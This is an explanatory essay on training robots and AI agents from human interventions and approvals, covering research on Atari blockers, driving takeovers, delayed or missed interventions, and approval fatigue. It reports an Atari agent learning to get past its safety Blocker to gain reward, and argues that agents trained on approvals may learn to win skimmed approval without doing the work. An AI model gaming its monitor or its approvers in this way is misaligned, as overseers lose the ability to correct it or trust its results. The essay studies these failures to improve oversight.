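In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a program to learn Atari video games by trial and error without ever making certain mistakes they called catastrophes. For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic move. The computer recorded each move as "blocked" or "not blocked", and the researchers used these labels to train a second program, the Blocker, which then replaced the human supervisor.

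In two games with simple catastrophes, the Blocker prevented all of them. In the third, *Road Runner*, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, and an early version of the Blocker failed. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames it had learned from. After retraining, deaths fell from 20 to one per 10,000 frames. The paper doesn't separate missed blocks from needless ones among the wrong labels, but the improvement suggests that a few wrong labels can make the Blocker much less effective.

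Catastrophes are rare, which helps explain this. In *Pong*, the supervisor labelled about 20,000 moves, of which only 120 were catastrophic. If he had missed 12 of those, 0.06% of the labels would have been wrong, but the Blocker would have lost a tenth of its examples of what to block.

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to driving. A person supervised a small robot car and took over when it drove badly. The program gives every action a score for how bad it is, and learns these scores from the timing of the takeovers.

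| Part of the drive | Label | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives and nobody takes over | Good enough | The action's cost is below a threshold |
| The last 15 steps before a takeover | Bad | The action's cost is above the threshold |
| The person drives | Example to follow | The person's action costs less than the alternatives |

Spencer and colleagues compared this method with HG-DAgger, an earlier method that learns only from what the person does after taking over. Both methods taught the car to get round a corner without collisions. The new method needed more driving by the person (311 steps instead of 223), but the car's steering was about 38% less jerky. Takeovers consist largely of emergency corrections, so a car that learns only from them learns to swerve. The new method also learns from the uneventful stretches, which provide examples of ordinary driving.

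Periods when nobody intervenes can be useful for learning, but Spencer and colleagues say their approach works when the supervisor is consistent. They told theirs to be as consistent as possible, whereas people who supervise automation for a living are often inconsistent.

### What misses do to the labels

Suppose a robot takes 10,000 steps, of which 200 (2%) are bad. Its supervisor catches 80 of the bad steps (40%) and never intervenes needlessly, so 9,920 steps go unchallenged, including 120 bad ones. If every unchallenged step is labeled "acceptable", the label looks very reliable because only about 1.2% of those steps are bad, but 60% of all the bad steps have been labeled acceptable.

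| Catch rate | Unchallenged steps that are bad | Bad steps labelled acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 40% | 1.2% | 60% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 5% |

The labels' high overall accuracy hides the missed interventions. If 2% of steps need intervention and the supervisor catches 40% of those, 98.8% of the labels are correct, but labelling every step acceptable without a supervisor would already achieve 98%.

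Late takeovers also produce wrong labels. If a car starts to drift 40 steps before the supervisor takes over, Spencer and colleagues' method labels the first 25 steps of the drift as good enough and the last 15 as bad. Those last 15 steps may include the car's attempts to steer back.

#### Errors that look right

A program can cope with misses fairly well if they are random. If supervisors take over after 40% of every kind of bad step and never after a good one, 60% of bad steps are wrongly labelled as good. With enough data, the program can still learn which behaviour to avoid, because only bad steps lead to takeovers.

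This no longer works if people consistently miss the same errors. Suppose 100 of the 200 bad steps are obvious errors, of which supervisors catch 80, and the other 100 look right and always get through. The catch rate is still 40%, but the errors that look right have the same labels as good steps, however much data the program collects. If the robot then learns to avoid all the obvious errors, takeovers fall from 80 to zero. Its developers may conclude that it no longer makes mistakes, when it still makes 100 that the supervisors miss.

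Training can even increase the number of such errors if they bring reward. In *Road Runner*, dying at the right moment let the program replay part of an easy level and score more points. The early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the program learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, and the Blocker did not block it. The death rate rose almost to the level without supervision. Saunders and colleagues presume that the position looked too different from the Blocker's training examples.

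People have blind spots too, like the computer in that case. The programmers who oversaw a coding agent, for example, corrected some silent defects far more often than others. An agent that learned from their corrections would get little practice at avoiding the defects they usually missed.

### Methods that allow for late or missing takeovers

One remedy is to ask supervisors how late they were. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people supervise simulated cars and rate each takeover from 1 (a minor mistake by the car) to 4 (the car had crashed, or the person could no longer save it). Supervisors were sometimes unintentionally late, either because they failed to react in time or because they waited to see whether the car would recover.

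The program uses the ratings to compare stretches of driving. It ranks a stretch without a takeover above one that ended in a takeover only if the supervisor was no more tolerant during the stretch without one. A stretch without a takeover under a distracted supervisor therefore doesn't count as better than one in which an alert supervisor took over.

The table shows how often test drives ended early, for example because the car crashed or left the road.

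| | Zhu and colleagues' method | HG-DAgger | Spencer and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Intersection | 40% | 45% | 44% |

On the highway, the method that treated the absence of a takeover as approval produced the fastest cars, but every drive ended early. Zhu and colleagues blame late takeovers, which led the program to underestimate how bad dangerous driving was. The researchers deliberately had supervisors tolerate larger errors as the cars improved, which put this method at a disadvantage. The test therefore shows how the method performs when supervisors are slow to take over, but provides little evidence of how it performs with prompt supervision. At the intersection, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

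When the researchers replaced the ratings with the level of tolerance they had asked supervisors to aim for, 58% of highway drives ended early instead of 34%. But supervisors can only rate the takeovers they make. To partly address this, the researchers also let cars drive unsupervised and automatically gave every early ending a rating of 4. Without this extra data, 50% of highway drives ended early. The unsupervised drives capture errors that end in a crash, but not those that go unnoticed because nothing happens.

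#### Not treating silence as approval

Another remedy is to draw no conclusion from the absence of a takeover. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that avoiding takeovers can be the wrong goal even if the supervisor never misses anything. In a simulated moon landing, the supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A program that learned only to avoid these stops did so by staying away from the ground. The program used RLIF, a method that gives a negative reward at the start of each takeover (*UniIntervene++*, 2026).

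Pronovost and colleagues instead start with a program that already has some idea of the task, and train it to maximise

−(interventions) − *ω* × (departure from the original program's behaviour)

where *ω* sets how strongly the program sticks to its original behaviour. If nobody intervenes, the program has no reason to change, but it doesn't become more confident that it was right. With this method the craft learned to land. The method also outperformed RLIF when interventions came late, and when the simulated supervisor missed some at random or made needless ones.

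Random misses are the easier case, though, and no people took part. If the original program makes an error that supervisors never catch, this formula does nothing to discourage that error. The original program also needs some useful skill to begin with. When the researchers started with one that had learned only from interventions, further training hardly improved it.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found another reason not to treat each unchallenged step as approved. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all. By the researchers' estimates, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't. The difference was that the robot had stopped making progress when people took over. If people judge progress over a period, their silence at any one step is very weak evidence about that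 step.

Their method rewards the robot for the person's corrective actions, which encourages it to act similarly. It also rewards completing the task, so success doesn't depend on whether anyone objected. In one test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in half of 30 attempts, while a robot trained with a competing method never did. The advantage in pouring coffee beans, 70% against 30%, comes from only ten attempts. The approach suits tasks like these, where success is easy to judge. It would be harder to use for an agent that writes reports, because someone would first have to find the errors in them.

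### Approving an AI agent's requests

Many AI agents ask for permission before certain actions. A user can approve or reject each request, interrupt the agent while it works or, with some agents, switch to automatic approval. A user who clicks "approve" without reading the request has not judged it, even though the click looks like better evidence than silence because the user had to act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

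As with disengagement reports, a rise in the approval rate may come from a better agent or from less careful users. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a month and users reject only wrong ones. In the first month, users approve 90% of requests and catch 80% of the wrong ones, which means the agent makes 125 wrong requests. In a later month, they approve 96%. If they still catch 80% of wrong requests, the agent now makes only 50, and users approve 10 of them. If the agent still makes 125, users now catch only 32% of them and approve the other 85.

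Automatic approval makes the figures even harder to interpret. Suppose a user reviews 1,000 requests by hand and rejects 50, or 5%. She then turns on automatic approval for 800 routine requests and rejects 40 of the other 200, or 20%. The higher rate makes her look stricter, but ten requests she would have rejected now go through unseen.

A programmer who switches to automatic approval isn't necessarily complacent, since she may sensibly let the agent finish and then test the result. Most of the supervision then happens after the agent has acted, and the approval log doesn't record it. Interruptions are also ambiguous, since a user may interrupt because she noticed an error, forgot to mention something, or changed her mind. A count of interruptions leaves out the errors she didn't notice.

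Mitchell and colleagues warn that approvals can feed back into training. If developers treat each one as a success, training will favour whatever gets approved, including confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Users then have less reason to look closely, so they approve more, which strengthens the tendency. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and nobody has shown how strong the effect is in practice, but each step is plausible. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Training on such approvals would reward an agent for a good plan even when it didn't follow it.

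Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at how people review as well as what they decide. If users spend less and less time on each request but approve the same share, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise, their approvals probably mean less. These are only warning signs, since an experienced user may be quick because she knows what to look for. Planting errors in the requests would test directly whether users still catch mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge people's performance.

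### When silence is still evidence

It would be a mistake to conclude that silence is worthless. Its value depends on how likely the supervisor was to intervene if something was wrong:

odds that an unchallenged step is bad = odds beforehand × miss rate ÷ (1 − needless rate)

where the needless rate is the share of good steps at which the supervisor intervenes. A supervisor who misses 5% of errors cuts the odds to about a twentieth, while one who misses 60% cuts them by less than half. Several weak supervisors can be as good as a strong one. If five people each miss 60% of errors independently, and none of them objects to a step, its chance of being bad falls from 2% to about 0.16%. If all five have the same blind spot, the silence of the last four adds nothing.

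Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build the chance of an intervention into the learning program. They assume that a person compares the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot:

chance of a takeover = Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − *c*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and *c* is the effort of taking over. If that effort is large, people will put up with a fairly poor action, so the program should infer less when they don't intervene.

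Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the method on a robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole. The arm succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of training with three supervised attempts each, while competing methods improved little. In a study with ten people, the formula predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network.

However, the formula depends on what the person expects the robot to do, and the method assumes these expectations are accurate. A complacent supervisor expects the robot to do well and stays silent whatever it does. The program would then count the supervisor's trust as evidence that the robot performs well. The method also uses only the current moment, although Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people respond to a lack of progress over time.

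#### Using a known miss rate

A developer who has measured the catch rate can divide the takeover rate by it to estimate how often the robot's action is bad, the same correction used for a log of interventions. Suppose supervisors take over 8% of the time when a robot picks up a glass by the rim, catch 40% of the bad grips and never intervene needlessly. Then about 20% of these grips are bad (8% ÷ 0.4). Of every 100 grips, 92 go unchallenged, and about 12 of those, or 13%, are bad. The program should therefore treat each unchallenged grip as having a 13% chance of being bad instead of labelling it acceptable.

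As in an audit, each kind of error needs its own catch rate. If supervisors catch only 10% of bad grips, the same 8% takeover rate means 80% of the grips are bad. Using an average catch rate for all errors would make the robot too cautious about obvious mistakes and not cautious enough about those that look right.

A developer who doesn't know how often people catch errors can leave the steps where nobody intervened unlabelled and train the robot only on what people do after they take over, as HG-DAgger does. The robot then isn't taught that missed errors are acceptable. But it also gets few examples of ordinary good behaviour, which is why Spencer and colleagues' car swerved more when trained this way.
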